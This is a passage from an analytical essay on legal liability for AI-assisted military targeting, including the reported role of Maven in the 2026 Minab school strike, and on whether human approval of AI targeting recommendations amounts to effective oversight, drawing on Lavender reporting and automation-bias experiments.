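The families would still face other obstacles. The integrator could argue that the commander's approval, not the screen, caused the deaths. The families might also have to prove their claim under the law of the country where the strike took place. Justice Samuel Alito warned in his dissent that Fluor would try to blame the military, demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders. A maker of targeting software would almost certainly do the same. The government could then invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence, and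 a court may dismiss a case that cannot go ahead without that evidence.

No court appears to have applied the *Boyle* defence or the combatant-activities exception to an AI model. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot to proceed, but that case concerned a consumer service and raised neither issue.

### Warnings, known limitations and usage policies

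The developer's specific warning about outdated information would help it meet the third *Boyle* condition, which the Court adopted partly so that suppliers would not gain by keeping quiet about risks. In an ordinary negligence case, the warning would also show that the developer had told an expert customer about the danger. A general notice that the model "may make mistakes" would help much less.

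A warning also proves that the supplier knew about the problem. The families' lawyers could argue that the developer should have fixed it, for example by including the age of the sources in the model's output. The integrator would be in a worse position if it had read the warning and still left the dates off the screen. If the developer had published the limitation, the government could hardly claim ignorance, although a note on page 60 of a technical report might not count as an adequate warning.

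If a developer's usage policy banned targeting, the developer could argue that the military had misused the model. But product liability law often requires makers to guard against foreseeable misuse, and news reports have made this use easy to foresee. A supplier that had accepted "any lawful use" would have largely given up the misuse argument. It could still argue that an unlawful strike fell outside the contract, but that would be harder if an error in its own product had helped make the strike unlawful.

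Monitoring could increase a supplier's legal exposure. If its staff could see that analysts were using a model to rank buildings as targets and did nothing, victims' families could argue that the supplier had notice of the danger. A supplier that cannot see any prompts, as Anthropic cannot with Claude Gov, has a stronger defense against that claim. Suppliers may therefore have a legal reason to avoid the access that would help them enforce their own limits.

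### Who pays and who is culpable

Contracts can move the cost of a failure from one organisation to another. A warranty is a promise that a product meets a certain standard. If the product falls short, the buyer can claim against the supplier, but people outside the contract, such as victims' families, usually cannot. Standard federal terms for commercial products include a warranty that the product is fit for the purpose described in the contract, but they generally exclude the supplier's liability to the government for indirect losses. The prototype agreements that AI companies signed in 2025 may have different terms.

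An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Suppose a court found the integrator negligent and ordered it to pay $1 million for each of the eleven deaths. If the Pentagon had agreed to cover everything above $2 million, taxpayers would pay $9 million of the $11 million. Federal law generally prevents agencies from making such open-ended promises, but Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, allows them for unusually hazardous risks. No AI supplier is publicly known to have such an indemnity for targeting work. Suppliers have more reason to seek one since *Hencely*, and Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026) reported that contractors were likely to reconsider their approach to risk and their prices.

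A payment does not establish guilt. In the airliner case, the United States agreed in 1996 to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal responsibility. A court-martial could also convict an analyst of dereliction without giving the families anything.

### The records an inquiry would need

Investigators would have to reconstruct what the software showed and what people did with it before they could apply any of these rules. The table lists the main records for a case like the warehouse strike and who probably holds them.

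| Record | What it could establish | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Which model produced the ranking | Host and integrator |
| Developer's tests and warnings | What the developer knew about the weakness | Developer; copies with its customers |
| Prompts, outputs and tool calls | What the analyst asked and what the model returned | Host or military unit |
| Source files, with dates and corrections | Whether newer information existed | Intelligence agencies |
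| Screen designs and approvals | Who decided to leave out the dates | Integrator and Pentagon |
| Monitoring scores and flags | Whether anyone had notice of a problem | Host; the supplier, if it runs the monitor |
| Times of each review and approval | How long each person had and took | Military command |
| Training, staffing and legal reviews | What the analyst and commander had to check | Military command |
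| Contract, warranties and indemnities | Who must pay | Pentagon and suppliers |

The original output matters even if investigators have the exact model, because running the model again may not reproduce it. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different summary each time. A ranking may also depend on a database that has changed since the strike.

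No single organisation holds all these records, and the military controls most of those about its own conduct. An independent inquiry would need legal power over the companies and access to classified networks.

### What inquiries have found about the 2026 Iran war

No official inquiry appears to have published a finding about AI's role in any US strike in Iran. The most important case is the attack on a school in Minab on February 28, 2026, the first day of the war. The Pentagon's investigation began in March and included interviews with service members (The Jerusalem Post, *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*). Lawmakers demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date, and Bloomberg reported that officials planned to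 wait until after the midterm elections. The Pentagon does not appear to have released the report by early December, a month after the elections.

In September, a UN fact-finding mission reported that two cruise missiles had killed 157 people at the school, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. It also found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed war crimes at Minab and in a second strike, on a sports complex and homes in Lamerd. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, and US Central Command denied responsibility for the Lamerd strike.

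News accounts differ on which crime the mission identified. EconoTimes quotes a finding that the Minab strike was directed against a civilian object, while Gulf News quotes a UN statement about indiscriminate attacks. The mission may have applied a different crime to each strike. Anzalone (2026) wrote in *UN Report* that the mission found the United States had "intentionally targeted a school building". An attacker can intentionally target a building without knowing that it is a school, and under article 30 that lack of knowledge could decide whether someone is guilty. The mission's "reasonable grounds" standard is also lower than the standard for a criminal conviction. None of these accounts describes a UN finding about AI.

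The reported details about AI come from unnamed people involved in the Pentagon's review, who spoke to Bloomberg. They said that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility, that Maven recommended it as a target, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. They also said no specialist in civilian harm had assessed the site. Bloomberg did not report that the software had ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision.

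*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) is a partisan newsletter article based largely on Bloomberg's report. Its headline goes too far, since the Pentagon has published no such conclusion. The article includes Palantir's reply that the company "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It also cites a report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. If that is right, an inquiry that examined only Maven's logs would miss an important record. None of this establishes whether a language model contributed to the recommendation, because Maven includes other software.

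Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, according to Erfan, and Central Command has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. These changes do not prove that the earlier software caused the strike. US federal courts do not allow plaintiffs to use later safety improvements as proof of negligence or a defect, partly because allowing this would discourage companies from making them.

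## What human approval must include to count as oversight

When an officer clicks "approve" on a recommended target, the click records formal approval but does not show that the officer would have noticed a mistake. Approval counts as effective oversight only if it makes harm less likely or less severe, which is roughly how Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define effectiveness in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They warn that a badly designed arrangement can create an illusion of control by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

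Many policies require little more than a click of approval. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, and an agency can avoid such a restriction by having a clerk approve everything. Another 14 emphasise an official's freedom to disagree with the algorithm. Only seven call for "meaningful" human involvement, and none defines it precisely.

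### Five conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue that people can oversee a system effectively only if they have the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and suitable intentions. This suggests that someone reviewing a model's recommendations needs enough time, evidence beyond what the system selected, competence, and the authority to refuse without penalty.

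Suppose a model recommends striking a building as a weapons store because lorries unload heavy sacks there at night. The building is a bakery, and drone video from that week shows people queuing for bread every morning. A captain who meets all five conditions watches the video and rejects the target.

If the captain has only 30 seconds, the video is no use, because finding and watching it takes four minutes. More time would not help if the screen showed only the three photographs of lorries that led the model to its conclusion. The captain could study them for an hour and still agree with the model, because the lorries do look suspicious. Without training, the captain might watch the video and mistake the queue for fighters collecting weapons.

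A captain without authority may recognise the bakery but only be able to type a comment that nobody has to read before the strike. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options". *Don't blame me* (2026) found, in an experiment with a drone crash, that taking away real choices may also weaken people's sense of knowing what is going on. Finally, the captain may be free to reject the target, but the unit may have to propose 50 targets a day and its last reviewer may have lost the job for falling short. That captain will probably still reject an obvious bakery but approve doubtful targets.

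People who refuse should be protected, but they may still have to explain a refusal, because a reviewer who rejects everything out of caution could leave soldiers exposed to attack. If the software requires a written reason for every refusal and none for an approval, however, approving becomes the easier choice at the end of a long shift. Asking for a sentence either way would mean that refusing no longer takes extra work.

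Oversight can fail even when all five conditions hold. A captain who wanted revenge on the neighbourhood might recognise the bakery and approve the strike anyway, which is why Sterz and colleagues include the overseer's intentions. Attention matters too, because even a conscientious person's mind wanders during hours of uneventful monitoring.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green thinks requiring human oversight can do harm as well as fail to prevent it. He argues that people are generally bad at telling which of an algorithm's outputs are wrong, so the requirement removes few errors. But it still reassures lawmakers and the public, so agencies can adopt faulty systems that would otherwise have met more resistance. When one of these systems hurts someone, the blame falls on the official who approved the output rather than on the leaders who bought the system or the company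 that sold it.

In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet according to Green, the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the vendors more responsible than the detective. This is a version of the moral crumple zone in which a rule requiring human review makes the operator easier to blame.

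Green also criticises the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State v. Loomis*, which let judges consider a computer's estimate of a defendant's risk as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, its flaws can affect the sentence too. Armed forces can face the same difficulty if they praise a system for greatly speeding up targeting and then assure critics that it only offers suggestions.

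The argument is weakest in claiming that people cannot catch the errors. Green acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's mistakes, and Sterz and colleagues cite other cases where operators caught a machine's errors. Green attributes the failures to agencies adopting algorithms because they outperform people, then asking the same people to check them. But a reviewer does not have to outperform the model at the whole task. The captain might be bad at finding weapons stores in a thousand satellite photographs and still recognise a bread queue. Oversight is much more likely to work when the reviewer has a specific question to answer and information that the model did not use.

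An approval step also does not have to shift the blame onto the approver. Gaube and colleagues propose several layers of oversight: people who check individual outputs, specialists who look for patterns of failure and can have the system redesigned, and compliance officers who enforce the rules. If each layer has its own duties, an inquiry cannot easily blame only the person who gave approval.

These replies show that oversight can work, and Green does not completely deny this. He wants agencies to justify an algorithm in a public report, include experimental evidence that people can oversee it, and get approval from the public or an elected body before using it. None of the replies gives an agency a good reason to skip that test. The Pentagon could not publish a full report on a classified system, but it could show the results to the congressional defence committees.

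Testing might also show that a person should not intervene. The US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn (2025) uses this example in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* to argue that involving a person does not automatically reduce risk. Green adds that even perfect review would not answer objections to a system's purpose, such as expanding surveillance.

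### How many errors get through

Imperfect reviewers can still stop many errors. In a hypothetical example, a system produces 1,000 recommendations a day, of which 100 are wrong. Reviewers catch 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly reject 5% of the right ones, so they approve 895 recommendations, 40 of them wrong. If overload cuts the catch rate to 20% and nothing else changes, they approve 935, 80 of them wrong.

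| Reviewers' performance | Wrong approvals | Right approvals | Share of approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Catch 60% of errors | 40 | 855 | 4.5% |
| Catch 20% of errors | 80 | 855 | 8.6% |
| Catch 5% of errors | 95 | 855 | 10% |

The general formula for the share of approvals that are wrong is:

e(1 − c) / [e(1 − c) + (1 − e)(1 − r)]

Here *e* is the proportion of recommendations that are wrong, *c* is the proportion of wrong ones that reviewers catch, and *r* is the proportion of right ones that they reject. The number of wrong approvals is *e*(1 − *c*) times the number of recommendations.

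When *c* equals *r*, as in the last row of the table, the reviewers do no better than rejecting cases at random. They reduce the number of strikes but not the share that are mistaken. If *c* falls below *r*, they increase that share, as Green fears will happen when people override an algorithm for bad reasons. A minimum rejection rate would therefore be a poor safeguard. Green reports that some European guidance treats a decision as fully automated if the reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often, but a unit could meet a quota by rejecting every tenth case without reading it.

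Good reviewers can still approve mostly wrong results when a system is very inaccurate. At Detroit's 96% error rate, if detectives caught nine out of ten wrong matches and never rejected a right one, about 70% of the matches they approved would still be wrong.

Overload is hard to see in an ordinary log. In the example, the approval rate rises only from 89.5% to 93.5% while the number of wrong approvals doubles. A commander could detect the change by mixing in recommendations known to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch, much as airports test X-ray screeners with images of weapons.

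Four reviewers working ten hours each have 2,400 minutes in total, or 2.4 minutes for each of the 1,000 recommendations. That is less than the captain needed for the drone video alone. Giving every case ten minutes would take 17 reviewers. If the system started to produce 2,000 recommendations a day, the four reviewers would have only 1.2 minutes per case. Even if they maintained their catch rate and the system's error rate did not change, they would approve 80 wrong recommendations instead of 40. If their catch rate fell to 20%, they would approve 160.

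An AI tool that is much more accurate than human analysts may still make more mistakes in total if it produces far more targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said that analysts could once produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza, whereas an AI tool called Habsora, or "the Gospel", produced 100 a day. *Israel Built An 'AI Factory' For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the NZ Herald, reports his figures. If the analysts were wrong 10% of the time and the tool only 1%, the analysts would make five mistakes a year and the tool would make one a day, though an army might not attack every target on the list.

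Correct AI recommendations can also increase destruction. The law of war allows armies to attack lawful targets but does not require them to, and in the past armies often could not find and strike them all. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, argues that AI weakens this practical restraint, but concedes that nobody yet knows whether armies would be less destructive without AI. A reviewer who considers one building at a time cannot limit the total number of strikes, so someone more senior has to decide how many are too many.

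### Why a second reviewer may add little

A second reviewer who also caught 60% of errors, independently of the first, would reduce the 40 wrong approvals to 16. But the two reviewers together would reject about 88 good recommendations instead of 45.

Two people looking at the same screen do not make independent mistakes. Suppose that 30 of 100 wrong recommendations rest on outdated records and the screen shows no dates. Neither reviewer can catch those 30. The first reviewer catches 60 of the other 70, and an equally good second reviewer catches eight or nine of the remaining ten. About 31 wrong recommendations still get through, so adding the second reviewer prevents about nine errors instead of the 24 it would prevent if the reviewers' mistakes were independent. The result could be worse if the second reviewer sees that a colleague has approved the case and therefore checks it less carefully.

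Showing the first reviewer the dates could help more than hiring a second reviewer. If a unit has two reviewers, one of them should work from a different source, such as new drone footage, and reach a conclusion before seeing the other's.

### Lavender

The most disputed account of human approval in practice concerns Lavender, an Israeli system that organises information about suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. On April 3, 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, reported that the military had let Lavender guide its choice of people to bomb in Gaza (The Washington Times, 2024). The magazine relied on six unnamed intelligence officers, one of whom said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that it was a man. At that pace, one person could review 1,000 recommendations in about five and a half hours.

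Israel's military, the IDF, denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It told The Guardian that the supposed system was simply a database for comparing intelligence sources, and that its directives required analysts to examine every target independently. In another statement, last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) said that Lavender could not be the sole basis for choosing a target, that an authorised intelligence officer had to approve the analyst's finding, and that a commander then decided whether to strike.

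The denial mostly describes the rules, which analysts under pressure may not have followed. Its claim about prediction also conflicts with the accounts of three sources, who told the Post that Lavender scored each person on how likely they were to be a militant.

The Post's investigation casts doubt on the 20-second figure, because it found that analysts took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation from Lavender or Habsora. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites that article and concludes that the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably incorrect. That seems right about the military as a whole, but one soldier told the Post that poorly trained colleagues in the Gaza division had attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person said that at times the only corroboration required was that the target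 was male, which could easily be checked in 20 seconds.

The New York Times article *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) reports similar variation. At least eight officers said that the amount of checking differed between units. Some officers confirmed a man as a militant only after overhearing him talk about his role in Hamas's military wing. Three officers said that in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The IDF denied that this was policy and said that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot settle the matter without access to the systems. Still, variation between units would explain most of the conflicting testimony.

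The argument over how many seconds each approval took has drawn attention away from the other conditions for oversight, which later reporting suggests were also poorly met. According to two of the Post's sources, the military had required two pieces of human intelligence to support a prediction from Lavender and cut this to one when the war began. Six officers told the Times that the databases sometimes contained outdated information. Five said that their superiors encouraged many analysts to propose a certain number of targets each day, and an officer whose testimony appears in the AI Incident Database recalled the demand as "Bring us more targets." Even with hours to review a target, an analyst could have relied on an old address, and the pressure to propose more targets was a good reason not to question it.

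Senior commanders were a second layer of review, but they could not tell from the reports whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person, so they did not know which findings needed the closest attention. A former official told the Post that even the person who prepared a report might not have known where a finding came from.

### The Maven Smart System

The Pentagon's Maven Smart System grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 to find objects of interest in drone footage, because there was more of it than analysts could watch. The system now combines image recognition with other intelligence to help staff find and prioritise targets. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of the targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had needed more than 2,000 people.

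This is an impressive gain in efficiency, but we can infer little from it about oversight. If the larger staff had spent an average of four hours' work on each target, a staff one-hundredth the size would have 2.4 minutes for each at the same rate of output. Much of the old work was presumably copying, sorting and passing on information, which software can do without any loss of judgement. But some of the people doing this work might have noticed that a photograph was old or a name was wrong. Whether Maven's users can replace those checks depends on how much of the saved time they spend reviewing targets rather than finding more.

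In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used Maven extensively. Kahn and colleagues say that information that used to take hours or days to reach senior commanders arrived within minutes, and the system helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short period. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers it unclear whether analysts could properly assess Maven's recommendations. The Pentagon could clarify this by disclosing, at least to Congress, how many recommendations its staff reviewed each day, how long they spent on each and how many they rejected. It does not appear to have published any of these figures.

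The strike on the school in Minab shows that an approval proves little by itself. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a Washington Post report in which a person familiar with the strike said that the military had identified the building as a factory and approved it as a target. A second person did not know whether the United States had hit the school by accident or had mistaken it for a nearby arms depot. If the first account is right, the target went through the formal approval process, which failed to identify that children were there.

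Palantir's new function for rechecking the intelligence behind a target could help with this kind of error if it looks for newer images or checks databases that the first recommendation did not use. If it only rereads the same outdated record, it will help no more than a second reviewer looking at the same screen.

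## Evidence on human oversight under cognitive load

A newer image helps only if the reviewer has enough attention left to look at it properly. Cognitive load is the demand that a task and its conditions place on a person's attention and working memory, which holds what the person is keeping in mind. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites research that puts the limit of working memory at about four items when people cannot rehearse them. An analyst keeping a grid reference, a call sign and a deadline in mind has little room left for the date on a photograph.

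A reviewer can fail by trusting the machine too much (automation bias) or by rejecting its recommendations more than their accuracy warrants (algorithm aversion). Experiments with military personnel have reported both, but most participants seem to have been rested and doing one task for a short time.

### Why load might weaken a reviewer

Other work takes attention away from reviewing. An analyst who checks targets may also have to follow a chat channel, answer a radio and keep a log. With attention divided this way, the analyst can look at a photograph without comparing it with the recommendation.

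Attention also fades when little happens. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Reviewing a model that is nearly always right is a similar job, because the errors are rare. Young and Stanton propose in *Attention and automation* that a person's attentional capacity also shrinks to fit an undemanding task. If they are right, an hour of easy approvals would leave a reviewer poorly prepared for a difficult case.

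Finally, a tired analyst can save effort by accepting the software's recommendation that a building is a barracks instead of studying the evidence. If the model is right 99 times in 100 and a hurried analyst only 90, this may even be sensible, because deferring to the model produces fewer mistakes. But the approval then adds nothing, because the reviewer was there to catch the model's occasional errors.

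### Experiments that varied the workload

The standard review of this research is Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). It covers complacency, which is checking an automated system too little, and automation bias, which leads people to act on wrong advice (errors of commission) or fail to act because the system raised no alarm (errors of omission). They conclude that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both.

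"Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation" (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reports that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention. Both complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. This is discouraging for any policy that relies on telling officers to stay critical, although training could still reduce the number of errors, or even halve it.

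*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, published by Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh in 1993, is one of the clearest demonstrations that people monitor automation less well when they have other tasks. Participants in a flight simulation steered by hand and managed fuel while an automated system monitored the engines. They were supposed to notice when the system missed an engine fault. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system caught far fewer of its failures than those with the variable one. When monitoring the engines was their only task, people detected the failures very well with either system.

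Cognitive load was therefore harmful in combination with steady performance. Both conditions are likely when an army uses software regularly, because it will want a consistent tool and will fill the time saved with other work. Kahn and colleagues cite a later review that similarly found people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

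High measured cognitive load may sometimes reflect careful checking. In 2018 David Lyell, Farah Magrabi and Enrico Coiera reported on 120 medical students who prescribed drugs with the help of simulated software that was sometimes wrong (*The Effect of Cognitive Load and Task Complexity on Automation Bias in Electronic Prescribing*). More complex cases increased the students' load, but students who missed a prescribing error reported lower load than those who caught it, perhaps because they put less effort into checking.

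This result is consistent with the flight simulation if the effect of load depends on its source. Other tasks take attention away from checking, but the effort of checking also adds to load. An army that measured only its reviewers' mental effort could therefore mistake careful reviewers for overloaded ones. It would learn more by recording their other tasks.

### What the military experiments tested

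#### Identifying aircraft

The largest relevant experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), had 9,000 participants, about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. They had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants completed ten rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. The experimenters described its source as either extensively tested or still in testing.

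People's willingness to change their answer in response to AI advice depended on their background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted probability of a change was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among beginners, who may know enough about AI to trust it but not enough to see its limits.

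A changed answer is not necessarily a mistake, though, because the advice may have been right. The average participant had identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to accept advice. The curve is therefore a better description of reliance than of bias.

In the experiment, participants were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answer after AI advice in the harder rounds, which hints at an effect of load. But these rounds always came last, and they completely hid one of the three identifying features. The increase could have come from pressure, growing tiredness with the survey, or a reasonable decision to take advice when the picture did not contain the answer.

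In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets switched to a wrong answer suggested by the AI in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and civilians did so in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. When the AI was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjustment for factors such as practice scores and AI background.

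The gap is large, but the experiment can't show that military training caused it, because people weren't randomly assigned to attend West Point. The cadets volunteered in return for a little course credit, and they answered three years after the civilians, when AI was more familiar. They were also better at the task, averaging 77% in practice against the civilians' 52%. Statistical adjustment can account for the practice scores, but not for the different dates or the kind of person who joins the army.

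Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the source was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested. The civilians in the comparison made almost no distinction. An army should want its officers to pay attention to test results, although a description on a screen is a much simpler signal than a real test report.

The study's figures for algorithm aversion, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for civilians, are less convincing. Four of the nine possible conditions in each round involved AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each should have produced about 524 rounds with such advice:

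236 × 5 × 4/9 ≈ 524

The cadets' percentage is based on 516 rounds, which seems to be all of them, including those where the AI agreed with the cadet. The AI would have been right in about 258 of these, and the study counts 229 of those, or 89%, as aversion. It is more likely that most cadets had already given the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed than that they rejected good advice so often. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

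Similar arithmetic suggests that the rates understate automation bias. A cadet whose first answer was wrong had nothing to change when the AI gave the same wrong answer. If 77% of the cadets' first answers were right, as in practice, wrong advice would have misled them in about 11% of the cases where it could have.

#### Approving strikes

An Israeli study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), came closer to a real targeting decision. Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a detailed replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The difference was greatest for strikes likely to cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received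 more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The finding suggests that soldiers do not automatically regard a computer as more objective than a colleague, at least when civilians' lives are plainly at stake. This matters because many writers on military AI have assumed the opposite. But officers who prefer a human source may still be poor at spotting bad targets. If only half the strikes proposed by each source were justified, and officers approved 80% of the analysts' proposals and 70% of the software's, they would favor the analysts but still approve far too many of the software's proposals.

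The study also has limited relevance to a busy targeting cell. Nothing in Shereshevsky's account indicates that participants had to hurry, do other work or review a long series of recommendations. A person may think much less about the civilians when considering the fiftieth strike of a shift than when considering a single strike. The study therefore doesn't contradict the Israeli officers who described approving names from Lavender in seconds.

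#### Deciding whether to shoot

Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each played a gunner protecting soldiers on reconnaissance and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip a stranger approached or walked past a friendly soldier, and the trainee had to decide whether to shoot. The rules allowed shooting only after the trainee had positively identified hostile intent. Some clips had labels like those produced by object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong.

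Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to how often the trainees chose correctly. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees relied on their own eyes, perhaps partly because the briefing had warned them that labels could be wrong.

Their eyes were not always reliable. In one of the two scenes, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. The published estimates for the sharper footage give an average of 0.84 and an effect of 1.72, which is added for the rifle and subtracted for the camera. If these come from a logit model, the usual kind for this method, the probability of a correct decision is:

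p = 1 / (1 + e^−(0.84 ± 1.72))

That works out at about 93% for the rifle and 29% for the camera, so the trainees seem to have shot the person with the camera more often than not. A correct label should have helped there, but the analysis did not estimate the effect of labels on the camera clips separately, so it may have missed a benefit. Still, the result is troubling for anyone who expects people's own perception to make up for a machine's mistakes.

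With only 81 participants, the study could also have missed a moderate effect. For correct labels in the same footage, the estimate was 0.00 with a standard error of 0.21, which is compatible with anything from a one-third reduction in the odds of a correct decision to an increase of about one half, relative to the average. Dobos and colleagues call for research in more complex and stressful simulations.

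#### How much load the experiments imposed

| Study | Time pressure | Second task | Fatigue | Long run of correct advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft | No | Ten short rounds | No; right or wrong at random |
| Kahn and colleagues | 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft | No | Survey took a median of 12 minutes | No; right or wrong at random |
| *Black Box Warfare* | None described | None described | None described | None described |
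| Dobos and colleagues | Clips of about 20 seconds | No | Twelve short clips | No; right and wrong labels mixed |

Three of the studies imposed some time pressure, but none is known to have combined it with the competing tasks and consistently accurate automation that caused problems in the flight simulation. The low rates of automation bias in these studies are encouraging, but they apply to people who can concentrate on a recommendation. They are weak evidence of how a crew would respond six hours into a watch, after seeing 300 correct recommendations in a row.

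How often errors occur probably matters as much as tiredness. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to search cluttered images, similar to baggage scans, for a tool (*Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*). People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. In the aircraft studies, the advice was wrong about half the time, which may have made errors easier to catch than they would be with a more accurate military system.

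### Two air-defence failures

Real crews under cognitive load have made fatal mistakes both by accepting what a system indicated and by acting against it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a series of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. An established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings made the error more dangerous.

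The Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and received no friendly reply to its electronic query. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had emphasised reacting quickly and trusting the system rather than spotting false alarms. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

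The crew had little independent information with which to challenge the classification, and if it had been right, waiting could have killed them. Automation bias may have contributed to their decision, but so did the Army's choice of training and settings.

In 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner despite correct data from the ship's Aegis system. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's investigation supports a narrower version. Aegis recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter would.

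The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down the airliner, only about seven minutes after take-off. The investigators thought stress and fixation on the task had probably played a large part. After one sailor reported a signal associated with military aircraft, others seem to have unconsciously fitted later information to the belief that they were facing a fighter. The displays showed the altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so someone had to remember one reading and compare it with the next, which is the kind of work that cognitive load disrupts.

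Some of the crew misread or misremembered the computer's data and passed on the mistake. The crew don't appear to have considered the data and decided that their own judgement was better, so "algorithm aversion" is an imperfect name for this failure. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS *Sides*, followed the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. The comparison is limited because the airliner was not heading for his ship, but it suggests that someone under less pressure could use the information.

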